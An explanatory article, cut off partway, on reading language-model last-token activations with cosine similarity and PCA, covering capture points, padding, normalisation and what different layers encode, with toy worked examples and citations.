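# Reading a language model's last-token activations with cosine similarity and two-component PCA plots

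## What is being read: the residual stream at the last token

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks compute internally. With a language model, the kind of network behind chat assistants, a common first step is to run a set of prompts through it, keep one list of internal numbers per prompt, and see which lists are similar. Researchers mostly do this with a table of cosine similarities, which compares the prompts pair by pair, and principal component analysis (PCA), which reduces each list to a point on a flat scatter plot. PCA has been used this way since at least 1991, when Jeffrey Elman applied it to the hidden states of a small recurrent network to follow how they changed as the network processed a sentence word by word, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026).

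What the two pictures can show depends on what the numbers are and where in the model they come from.

### Tokens, layers and a running sum

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, it computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. It starts by looking up the vector for each token in the prompt. A vector is an ordered list of numbers, which one can also picture as an arrow from the origin to a point in a space with one dimension per number. A five-token prompt therefore enters the model as five vectors, each hundreds or thousands of numbers long.

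Those vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a model like Llama-7B. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings information from other positions in the prompt to each position. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network in its own right) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector that comes in; each computes an update and adds it on. For the vector $h$ at position $t$, layer $\ell$ does this:

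$$h'_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell-1,t} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1,1},\dots,h_{\ell-1,t})$$

$$h_{\ell,t} = h'_{\ell,t} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_{\ell,t})$$

Substituting each layer's result into the next gives

$$h_{\ell,t} = h_{0,t} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_{k,t} + \mathrm{MLP}_{k,t}\right)$$

where the two terms in the sum are the updates that layer $k$ adds at position $t$. So the vector at any layer is the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks have added since. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) traces the name to the fact that layers add to their input. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) made the framing popular, though Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, credit its introduction to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist.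 An activation is this vector at one layer and one position.

(The equations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector on its way into each block. Barez and colleagues leave it out too, on the ground that for a fixed input it comes close to a linear map plus a rescaling, most of which one can fold into neighbouring parts of the model.)

In a toy model with one layer and vectors of three numbers, the last token of the prompt "The capital of France is" might start at (1, 0, 0). Attention adds (1, 2, 0) and the MLP adds (0, 0, 1), so the activation at "is" after the layer is (2, 2, 1).

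### Why the last position

Attention is a form of weighted averaging. The model computes three vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and another's key sets a weight, and the first position receives the values summed with those weights. *MiniGPT* (2026), an account of building a small GPT from scratch, gives the operation in matrix form:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + M\right)V$$

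Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and $M$ is the causal mask. An entry of $M$ is 0 where the key belongs to the current position or an earlier one, and minus infinity where it belongs to a later one. The softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1, gives a score of minus infinity a weight of zero, so no information reaches a position from the tokens after it. The mask is necessary because the model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it, and a position with access to the next token could copy it.

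The MLP processes each position separately, so tokens affect one another only through attention, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out formally. Positions therefore differ greatly in what information they can hold. The first token attends only to itself, which *BOS Summary* (2026) treats as a wasted opportunity because later tokens keep attending to a vector that contains no information about the prompt. In "The capital of France is", the activation at "France" would be identical at every layer if "fell in 1940" replaced "is". Only the activation at "is" can depend on all five tokens.

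The last token can attend to every earlier token, but its vector may contain little information about them. The attention weights on early tokens may be close to zero. Training also shapes the last vector to predict the next token, so it summarizes the prompt only as far as that helps the prediction. At layer 0, before any attention, the vector holds only the word "is".

The last position is also where the model's prediction comes from. After the final layer $L$ the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the step as

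$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_{L,t})\right)$$

where LN is the normalisation. Each row of $W_U$ combines with the vector in a dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results), and the outcome is that token's score, or logit. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the toy case, skipping the normalisation, let the vocabulary have three tokens, with the row (1, 1, 0) for "Paris", (1, 0, 1) for "Rome" and (0, 0, 1) for "the". The activation (2, 2, 1) then gives scores of 4, 3 and 1, and probabilities of a little over 70 per cent for "Paris", 26 for "Rome" and 3.5 for "the".

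The same readout gives a next-token prediction at every position, and training uses all of these predictions. Continuing the text requires only the prediction from the last position, because the tokens that follow earlier positions, such as the one after "France", are already in the prompt. The last position is therefore also called the prediction position.

### Directions, and the hypothesis behind the pictures

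The length of an activation is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The toy activation (2, 2, 1) has a norm of 3, the square root of 9. A direction is a vector of length 1, and dividing an activation by its norm gives the activation's direction, here (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). The dot product of an activation with any direction is the activation's projection, which measures how far it extends along that direction. The projection of (2, 2, 1) onto (0, 0.6, 0.8) is 2.

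In the unembedding, directions have a meaning by construction: the further an activation reaches along the row for "Paris", the higher the score for "Paris". The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea to properties that are not tokens, such as the sentiment of a review or the truth of a statement. In Barez and colleagues' formulation, a property corresponds to a direction $\phi$ if the projection $\phi^\top h$ approximately measures how strongly the property is present, and if adding a multiple of $\phi$ to the activation changes the model's behaviour to match. In the strong version this holds for every concept, and a whole activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

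$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

The weaker version claims it only for some concepts.

The heat map and the scatter plot are worth drawing only if activations are, in some sense, sums of meaningful directions. If they are, two prompts that share their strongest properties should have activations with a small angle between them, and a plot along two well-chosen directions may make a property visible. Otherwise, the cosine between two lists of 4,096 numbers can still be computed, but it has no obvious meaning.

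Researchers test the hypothesis in two ways. A probe is a simple classifier, usually a linear one, trained to predict a label from activations. If it succeeds on prompts it was not trained on, the information can be extracted from the activations. An intervention changes an activation while the model runs, for example by adding a direction to it, to see whether the output changes as expected. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "formation", whether the model represents the information this way, from "use", whether the model relies on that representation. A probe provides evidence only about formation.

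The evidence for linear representations is mixed. Lee and colleagues list linear representations of film-review sentiment, of the latitude and longitude of places, and of political leaning. They also list the days of the week, which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange in a circle, and the numbers in two-digit addition, which lie along a spiral in three other models. How a property is defined can matter as much as which property it is. In one experiment they describe, researchers tried to recover the stones on an Othello board from the activations of a GPT model trained on records of the game. Linear probes reached 62 to 75 per cent accuracy when they classified stones as "black" or "white", and 99 per cent in a middle layer when they classified them as "mine" or "yours". Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a particular model, location in the model,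 property and dataset. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

The angles between final activations can also change without changing the model's predictions. Barez and colleagues explain that the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, because one could rotate the axes, adjust the weights to match, and leave the computation unchanged. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it doesn't affect cosine similarity or PCA, but stretching an axis can change both. The token scores depend only on dot products between the final activation and the rows of the unembedding, so (leaving the final normalisation aside again) one could multiply the first entry of every final activation by 10, divide the first entry of every row by 10, and get identical predictions. The toy activation would become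 (20, 2, 1), which points almost straight along the first axis, and "Paris" would still score 4.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes the general form of this freedom, and *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) calls it surprising that ordinary Euclidean geometry still sometimes tracks meaning. A trained model has fixed weights, so its cosines have definite values, but its predictions alone do not determine those values. A high or low cosine therefore needs other support before it counts as evidence about meaning.

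### The routine in outline

A researcher assembles *n* prompts and labels each one, for example as true or false. The researcher then runs the model on each prompt separately and saves the last token's activation at one chosen layer. This produces *n* vectors of *d* numbers each.

The researcher then makes two calculations. The first is the cosine similarity of every pair of activations, arranged in an *n* by *n* table that most people display as a heat map. The table is symmetric and has 1 all along its diagonal, so it contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 separate comparisons. The second, PCA, subtracts the average activation, finds the two directions along which the set varies most, and records each activation's coordinates along them. These coordinates place each prompt on a scatter plot. The researcher colours the points by label, but neither calculation uses the labels. With 50 prompts and vectors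 of 4,096 numbers, the first calculation reduces 204,800 numbers to 1,225 similarities, and the second reduces them to 100 coordinates.

The colours can represent something other than the content of the prompts. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (ICLR Blogposts) applies a similar pipeline to GPT-2 Large and LLaMa-7B, and shows attention block outputs in blue and MLP block outputs in red.

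This routine is now standard enough to be taught in a university course. In Northeastern's *Week 4*, a session on representation geometry, students collect 20 to 30 puns and an equal number of sentences that are not puns, then extract the residual stream at the final token, "where the punchline lands". Without making a similarity table first, they draw PCA plots at layers 5, 15 and 25, with puns in one colour and the other sentences in another. They then answer which layer separates the two groups most clearly, whether the separation is clean or fuzzy, and what happens when they use a token from the middle of the sentence.

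Students spend the last 25 minutes of the hour finding a "pun direction". They subtract the average activation of the other sentences from that of the puns, then check on held-out sentences whether puns project further along the result. This is a stricter test than the plot because the held-out sentences weren't used to choose the direction. The worksheet also includes a question about whether to use the punchline word instead of the final token. The two often differ in a written pun, if only because the sentence ends in a full stop.

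## Extracting the activations

Getting one vector per prompt out of a model takes about ten lines of code. In outline:

```
acts = empty(n_prompts, n_layers + 1, width)

for i, prompt in enumerate(prompts):
    text   = format(prompt)       # raw text, or wrapped in a chat template
    ids    = tokenise(text)       # one start token or none, never two
    states = run_model(ids)       # one forward pass: states[layer][position]
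    last   = len(ids) - 1         # the last position
    for layer in 0 .. n_layers:
        acts[i, layer] = states[layer][last]

save(acts, labels, settings)
```

The formatting step determines the exact string, and the tokeniser turns it into a list of integers, one per token. A forward pass runs the model once over the whole list and computes a vector at every layer and position. The model doesn't need to generate any text. The inner loop keeps the vectors at the last position and discards the rest.

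For 50 prompts and a 32-layer model of width 4,096 (the length of each vector), the activations form an array of 50 by 33 by 4,096 numbers. The second dimension is 33 because it includes the starting vector, layer 0. At two bytes per number, the array takes up 13.5 MB. Storage grows quickly when more positions are kept. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) describes saving the newest token's vector at every step while a model of this size writes its answer, for up to 96 steps, which takes about 25 MB per answer.

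Mistakes in this procedure seldom raise an error, because a vector from the wrong token position, or from the wrong side of a normalisation step, has the same length (4,096 entries) as the correct one. The resulting plots also look plausible.

### Before or after a block

There are several places within a layer to copy a vector from. The ICLR Blogposts study uses six, and only two of them are the residual stream. In the notation of the layer equations, with the normalisations put back in:

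| Capture point in layer ℓ | What the vector is | Residual stream? |
|---|---|---|
| After the normalisation before attention | A rescaled copy of $h_{\ell-1}$ | No |
| Output of the attention block | The attention update alone | No |
| After adding that update | $h'_\ell$ | Yes |
| After the normalisation before the MLP | A rescaled copy of $h'_\ell$ | No |
| Output of the MLP block | The MLP update alone | No |
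| After adding that update | $h_\ell$ | Yes |

A plot of attention outputs at layer 15 shows only what attention adds at that layer, so it can miss a property that layer 10 added to the residual stream, even if that property is still present.

Two studies can both report "the residual stream at the last token" but use different vectors. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) captures the stream just before each of the two normalisations in every layer, which gives 64 vectors for the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The first is the token's starting vector, and the final layer's output is not included. *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models* (2026) and *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) use the output of each layer instead. The latter collects it with hooks, small functions that copy a vector as the model computes it, but describes the result as the stream after the attention update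 and a LayerNorm. That description would not fit a Llama-type model, where a layer's output includes the MLP update and has not passed through a normalisation.

Most researchers run open models through Hugging Face's Transformers library, which can return the activations without hooks. According to its documentation page *Model outputs*, the library returns one array for the starting vectors and one for the output of each layer, each with dimensions prompts × positions × width. Entry 0 holds the starting vectors, so entry 6 is the output of the sixth layer. In *nnterp*, a library that uses the same names for the parts of different models, the same array is `layers_output[5]`, because numbering starts at zero with the first layer.

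Papers also number layers in different ways. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average norm in Llama-3.2-1B rises from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31. That model has only 16 layers, so the numbering presumably counts two capture points in each. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) gives depth as a fraction from 0 to 1 and lists each model's layer count. This is clearer when models differ in depth, since layer 16 is halfway through Llama-3-8B-Instruct but only 44 per cent of the way through Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers.

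### The final normalisation

The last saved vector may come from before or after the normalisation that precedes the unembedding. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the last entry in the saved list doesn't always match the model's own final hidden state, because some models normalise or otherwise process that state before returning it. One therefore has to check each model's code. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, did this for the Llama and Qwen2 models in version 5.19.0 of Hugging Face's library and found that entries 1 to *L* − 1 are the raw residual stream, while entry *L* comes after the final normalisation.

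For a 32-layer Llama model, then, the list holds 32 raw vectors and one normalised one. The raw output of the last layer is missing, but a hook on that layer recovers it. Modular's documentation for its MAX library is less ambiguous because it lists one setting for every token's hidden states and another for the same states after the final norm.

The difference matters for both pictures. Llama models use a normalisation that divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight $g_j$:

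$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_j = g_j\,\frac{h_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k h_k^2}}$$

The division gives every vector the same norm, $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 for a width of 4,096. This affects PCA but not cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on norms. The weights then stretch some axes more than others, which also changes the angles between vectors.

The toy model shows how the normalisation can change a cosine similarity. Its activation for "The capital of France is" was (2, 2, 1). Suppose its activation for "The capital of Italy is" is (2, 1, 2), which also has a norm of 3. Their cosine similarity is 8/9, or 0.89. If the learned weights are (½, 1, 1), the normalised vectors point along (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2), and their cosine similarity is 5/6, or 0.83. A chart of similarity by layer can therefore jump at the last layer simply because that is the only entry that has been normalised.

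### Padding and start tokens

Running prompts in batches saves time, but all the prompts in a batch need the same number of tokens. The tokeniser fills up the shorter ones with a padding token, on the right or on the left depending on a setting. Next to the five tokens of "The capital of France is", the prompt "Paris is" becomes one of these:

```
right padding:   Paris   is      pad     pad     pad
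left padding:    pad     pad     pad     Paris   is
```

In Python, index -1 means the last entry of a list. With left padding, it selects the prompt's last real token. With right padding, it selects a padding token for every prompt except the longest in the batch. A padding position can attend to the real tokens before it, so its vector resembles any other activation. Because the shorter prompts now share a final token that the longest one lacks, a scatter plot may separate prompts by length, and if the true statements happen to be shorter than the false ones, it will appear to separate them by truth.

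The tokeniser also returns an attention mask, a list with 1 for each real token and 0 for each padding token. With right padding, the sum of the mask minus 1 is the index of the last real token, the position that *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models* specifies. Running prompts one at a time, as in the pseudocode, needs no padding.

Tsatsos pads on the left, so index -1 selects the last real token, but the model must also receive the attention mask, or the real tokens will attend to the padding. Padding also shifts the tokens' positions. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's starting vector, so an "is" shifted from second place to fifth starts out different unless the code renumbers the positions. Llama models use only relative positions, inside the attention block, so the shift does no harm.

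Some models, such as the original Llama 2, have no usable padding token. In its notes on the model, Hugging Face tells users to add one and resize the embedding table. Many people reuse the end-of-text token instead, which works as long as the code uses the mask to locate the last real token. Code that searches for the first padding token may stop early if the prompt itself contains an end-of-text token.

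Start tokens cause a similar but smaller problem. The ICLR Blogposts study put a start token before every prompt because its LLaMa model was trained with one before every text. Tsatsos leaves it out to give each base model and its successors the same input. Either choice is defensible, but mixing them within one set of prompts is not, because later tokens attend to the first position. Many chat templates already contain a start token, so a tokeniser that adds its own produces two.

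### Three tokens called "the last token"

Suppose a researcher asks a chat model "Is Paris the capital of France?" The last word is "France" (or its final piece, if the tokeniser splits the word), and the last token of the text is the question mark. If the researcher uses the chat template, the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, the template adds tokens after the question mark to close the user's turn and open the model's. In Llama 3's template, the last of these tokens is a double line break.

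The model predicts something different at each of these positions. At "France" it predicts what follows the word, probably a question mark. At the question mark, it predicts whatever tends to follow a question on the web if the input is raw text, or the end of the user's turn if the input is in a template. It predicts the first token of the answer, "Yes" or "No", only at the double line break. Since training shapes each vector for its own prediction, a judgement about Paris may be easy to find at the line break but weak at "France", even though almost all the same words are available at both.

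A prompt can easily end in the wrong token. In the Transformers library, the part of the chat template that opens the model's turn is optional, and without it the last token is the marker that closes the user's turn. With raw text, a stray space at the end of the prompt can become a separate token.

Studies use all of these positions. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* reads the last token of the input prompt and calls this the conventional site for a probe. Liu and colleagues strip the closing punctuation and use no template, so they read the last word. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) reads the last token of the model's response, just before the end-of-text token. The activation there can depend on the whole response as well as on what the user asked.

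### Ending every prompt with the same token

The last token's starting vector remains a term in the sum at every later layer. If one prompt ends in "France" and another in "wheat", their starting vectors already differ, and this alone may make prompts cluster by their final word. When every prompt ends in the same token (and, in GPT-2, has the same length), the starting vectors are identical. The MLP blocks give equal outputs for equal inputs, so any difference between two prompts at the last position must then come from attention to earlier tokens.

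Liu and colleagues report a measurement consistent with this, though they interpret it differently. They tested 450 prompts with and without a final question mark. Cosine similarity fell from 1.0 to 0.6 with the question mark and rose from 0.0 to 0.6 without it. They conclude that cosine similarity is unstable under trivial format changes and recommend a PCA-based method, whose first component correlated above 0.98 between the two versions.

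A simpler explanation for the starting values is that they reflect the final token, which isn't what anyone wanted to measure. If every prompt ends in a question mark, the last-token vectors are identical at layer 0, so their cosines are 1. Without the question mark, the prompts end in different words, whose starting vectors have little in common. Attention then adds context in both versions, and the curves meet. The design may also explain much of the PCA result's stability. Liu and colleagues pool the activations of all layers, and their plots order the points by depth, which a question mark doesn't alter. The experiment compares two endings of a prompt rather than two positions in the same prompt, so it can't show how the content of "France" differs from that of the token after it.

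A chat template ends every prompt with the same tokens, so it supplies the control automatically. Liu and colleagues avoid templates to prevent artefacts, and Tsatsos avoids them because the comparison includes base models. With raw text, adding a fixed closing phrase such as "This statement is" also keeps the final tokens the same, but it changes what the model predicts.

The control covers only one token. The word before it can still affect the activation at the last position through attention, and topic, grammar and length still vary. The shared starting vector also stays in every activation. Centring removes it before PCA, but ordinary cosine similarity doesn't centre the activations, so the shared vector tends to raise every similarity.

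### Averaging over several tokens

The alternative to choosing one position is to average over a set *T* of them:

$$\bar{h}_\ell = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T} h_{\ell,t}$$

Tsatsos averages over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Another common choice for *T* is the tokens of the model's response. The model first generates the response, then a forward pass over the prompt and response together gives the vectors, which are averaged over the response tokens only.

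Activations at the last prompt position are computed before the model has written anything, and they require only one forward pass. But they depend on the token the model is about to write. If it begins most answers with "The", activations in layers near the output may look alike even when the answers are very different. Averaging activations over the response suits a property that runs through a whole answer, such as its tone. But the average varies with the sampling settings, and it reintroduces differences due to token identity. If a model refuses half of the prompts, the averages will probably separate refusals from other answers, perhaps based on little more than the wording of the refusals.

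Averaging also discards the order of the positions, and differences between them can cancel. If the toy activations (2, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 2) belonged to two positions in one response, their average would be (2, 1.5, 1.5). The first activation gives "Paris" a higher score than "Rome", and the second does the reverse, but the average gives both a score of 3.5.

Large first-position activations and zero-padding can both distort the norm of an average. The ICLR Blogposts study found that in LLaMa the first position has an unusually large norm for the great majority of tokens. An average over the last eight tokens of an eight-token prompt includes that position, which can then dominate the result. The hallucination study pads answers shorter than 96 steps with vectors of zeros. This is harmless for its purposes, but averaging over all 96 steps would halve the norm for a 48-token answer. Cosine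 similarities would not change, but PCA would partly sort the answers by length.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) standardizes each coordinate by subtracting its mean over all the response's tokens and dividing by its standard deviation, then averages within each paragraph. Each coordinate's average over the whole response is therefore zero, and a paragraph's vector shows how that paragraph differs from the rest of the response. This helps in following one answer from start to finish but removes much of what distinguishes one answer from another.

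### Numerical precision and library versions

Most models run in 16-bit arithmetic, usually bfloat16. This format covers a wide range of sizes but keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Between 256 and 512, for example, it can represent only even whole numbers. Float16, the other common format, has steps of 0.25 in that range but cannot go above 65,504. The residual stream grows with depth, so rounding may erase small differences in a large entry. Converting to 32 bits before calculating cosines or principal components doesn't restore the lost digits, but it reduces further rounding error in sums over thousands of entries.

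Storing the weights in fewer bits is a bigger change, because the activations then come from a slightly different model. Tsatsos loads the 32-billion-parameter models with 4-bit weights so that they fit in memory, and the smaller ones in bfloat16. A difference in activations between the larger and smaller models could therefore, in principle, come from the precision rather than the size.

The software can also change the vectors. Dumas (2025) points out in *nnterp* that libraries that reimplement a model may not reproduce its numbers exactly, while libraries that use the original code can be affected when that code changes. In version 4.54 of Transformers, the layers of Llama and Qwen models began to return a plain array instead of a tuple (a short list with the array as its first item). Code that took the first item to get the array then got only the first prompt of the batch. Dumas reports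 that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

### What to report

*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* has a good habit here. Each saved array comes with the model's name, the prompt string, the rule for choosing positions, the sequence length and the number of inputs that were cut short. For someone else to obtain the same vectors, a report also needs to state:

- the model's exact version, the precision of its weights and of the saved numbers, and the library version;
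- the full string after formatting, including any system prompt (Llama 3.2's template inserts the current date, so the same code can give different activations tomorrow);
- whether there is a start token, and which side the padding is on;
- the capture point, in words, and whether layer 0 is the starting vector or the first layer's output;
- whether any normalisation came before saving;
- the last token itself, decoded back into text, for every prompt if it varies.

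A methods section can cover most of this in a few sentences, for example: "We ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in bfloat16 under Transformers 5.19.0, one prompt at a time. We used the default chat template, with the model's turn opened and a single start token. We took the output of layer 16 of 32 at the last position, counting the starting vector as layer 0, and applied no normalisation. The last token was a double line break in every prompt. We saved the activations in 32-bit precision."

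## What the last position holds at different depths

The layer also affects what it means for two activations to be close. In early layers, prompts that share a template look alike whatever their subject, because the shared starting vector still dominates the last-token activation. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports cosine similarities of about 0.9 between last-token activations in early layers, both for factual prompts that the model completes correctly and for those where it makes something up. From the middle layers on, the similarity drops sharply for prompts where information about the subject reaches the last position. The paper's explanation is that prompts where little of this information arrives stay tightly clustered because the template is most of what they have in common.

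In late layers, closeness has more to do with what the model is about to write.

### Changing an input token or the last token

In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) looked for the depth at which this change happens. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B (version 0.3) and Qwen 2.5 7B prompts of the form "Let's do some calendar math. Three months from January is". Twelve intervals and twelve starting months give 144 prompts, and each month is the right answer to twelve of them. They compared only the scores of the twelve month names and took the highest-scoring one as the model's answer. Llama was right on 95 per cent of the prompts, Mistral on 85 and Qwen on 70.

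Their first intervention changes an input token. To push "January" towards "February" at layer $\ell$, they average the activations at the month token over all prompts with "February", subtract the same average for "January", and add the difference to the activation at "January":

$$V_\ell(\text{Jan},\text{Feb}) = \bar{h}_\ell(\text{Feb}) - \bar{h}_\ell(\text{Jan})$$

The answer to "Three months from January is" should then change from April to May. The size of the effect is the change in the gap between the scores for April and May. If April scores 4 higher than May before the intervention and 2 lower afterwards, the effect is 6.

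The second intervention adds a vector to the activation at the last token, "is". To compute this vector, they group the prompts by the month the model predicts, average the last-token activations in each group, and subtract one group's average from another's.

In all three models, changing the month token had its main effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and changing the last token had its main effect in the last third, with a sharp switch between the two. Because the starting month and the answer are both months, some link between them might have produced the first result, so Haim and McNamee also changed the interval ("Three" to "Four", for example) and got the same pattern. In two further tasks, with days of the week and clock times, the switch point differed from that in the first task by at most 2.5 per cent of the model's depth.

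This is probably because attention carries the month and interval to the last position somewhere before the switch, after which a change at "January" comes too late to matter. The early failure of the last-token intervention is less informative than it looks, because if the activation at "is" doesn't yet depend much on the answer, the group averages are nearly equal and adding their difference changes almost nothing.

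In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) gave Pythia-6.9B a multiple-choice question and replaced the whole activation at the position that generates the answer with one from a prompt about the sentiment of a film review. When they did this in early layers, the model still answered A, B, C or D, but in later layers it answered "positive" or "negative". The last position's activation in early layers is therefore largely replaceable, because the model can still rebuild what it needs from the other tokens.

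### Which distances track the prediction

Interventions on calendar prompts are little help in interpreting heat maps and scatter plots, which depend on distances. Haim and McNamee studied distances using sets of a thousand Wikipedia sequences, some of 15 tokens and some of 500 to 600. Every sequence ended in a full stop. They compared activations at the full stop, where the token is always the same, and at the fourth token from the end, which varies between sequences.

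For every pair of sequences they calculated the angle between the two activations, which is what cosine similarity measures, and the Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between the two points. They then calculated how far apart the model's two next-token distributions $p$ and $q$ were, using the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are the same:

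$$D(p,q) = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Finally, they correlated both angle and Euclidean distance with divergence at each layer. With identical tokens, both correlated positively with divergence, and increasingly so with depth. With different tokens, angle had no correlation with divergence in early layers but a clear positive one in the last phase, while Euclidean distance had no stable relationship with divergence at any depth. Shuffling the words of each sequence removed any consistent link between angle and prediction.

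The gap between the two measures has to come from norms, because

$$\|x-y\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + \|y\|^2 - 2\|x\|\|y\|\cos\theta$$

If different tokens have different norms for reasons unrelated to the prediction, the first two terms add noise that the angle doesn't have. PCA works with Euclidean geometry, so this is another reason to end every prompt with the same token. When the final tokens differ, a late-layer scatter plot may partly show norms that have nothing to do with the output, and the heat map is the better guide to which prompts call for similar continuations. (Strictly, the result for different tokens comes from positions just before the last. Haim and McNamee repeated it at the third token from the end, but not at the final one.)

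### Direction, norm and the softmax

Haim and McNamee explain the importance of angle by splitting the final activation into its norm and its direction $\hat{h}_L$:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_L) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\|h_L\|\, W_U \hat{h}_L\right)$$

The activation's direction determines which token scores highest. Its norm scales every score by the same factor, so a larger norm makes the distribution sharper without changing the order of the tokens. The toy activation (2, 2, 1) gave "Paris", "Rome" and "the" scores of 4, 3 and 1. Doubling it to (4, 4, 2) gives scores of 8, 6 and 2, which raises the probability of "Paris" from about 70 to 88 per cent.

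This formula leaves out the final normalisation, which Lombardo and colleagues include, as does *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025). RMSNorm turns (2, 2, 1) and (4, 4, 2) into the same vector, so in a Llama-type model the norm of the raw final activation has no effect on the output, including its sharpness. Haim and McNamee's argument therefore applies to the vector after normalisation. For the raw residual stream, the case for direction is stronger than they make it, at least at the last layer. At earlier layers, the norm can still affect the output indirectly. Each block takes a normalised copy of the activation as input, so doubling the activation leaves the next update the same size, and that update then changes the activation's direction only about half as much.

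They also tested angle and norm separately on the calendar task. In one test, they gave an activation the direction of the target group's average but kept its own norm. At the last token, this worked in the late phase. In the other, they kept the direction and changed the norm to the target group's average, which had no effect at any depth. The second test is weak if the groups' norms were similar to begin with, and they may well have been. In a LessWrong post on related work, Guda found that norms varied very little across the activations of the models tested.

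The direction-only version failed on input tokens at every layer, even at layers where adding a difference of averages had worked. This is hard to explain, since attention also takes normalised vectors as input and we would expect direction to be what matters there too.

### Clusters that share an answer

If the angles between late-layer activations depend on the predicted next word, two prompts about unrelated subjects can have similar activations because they call for the same next word. Suppose a researcher asks a chat model three questions in the same template, and the first entry of each activation represents content about capitals while the second represents content about spiders. The third is positive if the model is more likely to answer "Yes" and negative if it is more likely to answer "No".

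| Prompt | Answer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Paris the capital of France? | Yes | (3, 0, 1) | (3, 0, 9) |
| Is Rome the capital of France? | No | (3, 0, −1) | (3, 0, −9) |
| Do spiders have eight legs? | Yes | (0, 3, 1) | (0, 3, 9) |

At the middle layer, the cosine similarity is 0.8 between the two questions about France and 0.1 between the Paris and spider questions. At the late layer, these become −0.8 and 0.9. The topic is still present, since the first two entries are unchanged, but the late layers have added so much to the third entry that it dominates the cosine similarity.

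Anyone who saw only the late layer might look for a theme connecting Paris with spiders. This mistake is easier to make when the labels correlate with the answers, as when a model begins its reply to every harmful request with the same word.

The best evidence that this happens in real models comes from Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. They collected last-token activations for 9,181 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, clustered them at each layer, and compared the clusters with the subjects and with the correct letters, A to D. They scored each match with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. With five worked examples in each prompt, the match with subject in Llama 3 8B reached 0.82 near the start of the network. The pool has only five examples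 per subject, so prompts in the same subject probably shared much of their text, which would raise the score. After the middle of the network, the clusters no longer followed subject.

Whether the late clusters followed the answer instead depended on the model. After fine-tuning on such questions, Llama 3 8B formed four or five large late clusters, in each of which the most common answer letter made up over 90 per cent of the points. The overall match with the answers was still only about 0.25, in part because many points lay outside these clusters. In Llama 3 70B, the match reached 0.45 with fine-tuning and 0.35 to 0.40 with worked examples alone. In the 8B model with worked examples, it stayed below 0.05, although that version answered about as well as the fine-tuned one. A model can evidently choose between answers without its activations forming a cluster for each. A late cluster may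 therefore reflect a shared answer, but this has to be checked.

Guda's measurements give another reason for caution, this time about PCA. Averaged over depth, the unembedding row of the predicted token lay 84 to 87 degrees from the directions in which activations varied most across prompts, and the angle narrowed only somewhat near the end. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are usually within a degree or two of 90, so there is some alignment, but not much. The first components of a late-layer plot need not show the prediction, then. (They still might in a set of yes-or-no questions, where the choice depends on the difference between two rows and not on either row alone.)

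### Decoding the activation

One way to check is to convert the activation into token scores. The logit lens applies the model's own final readout to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing:

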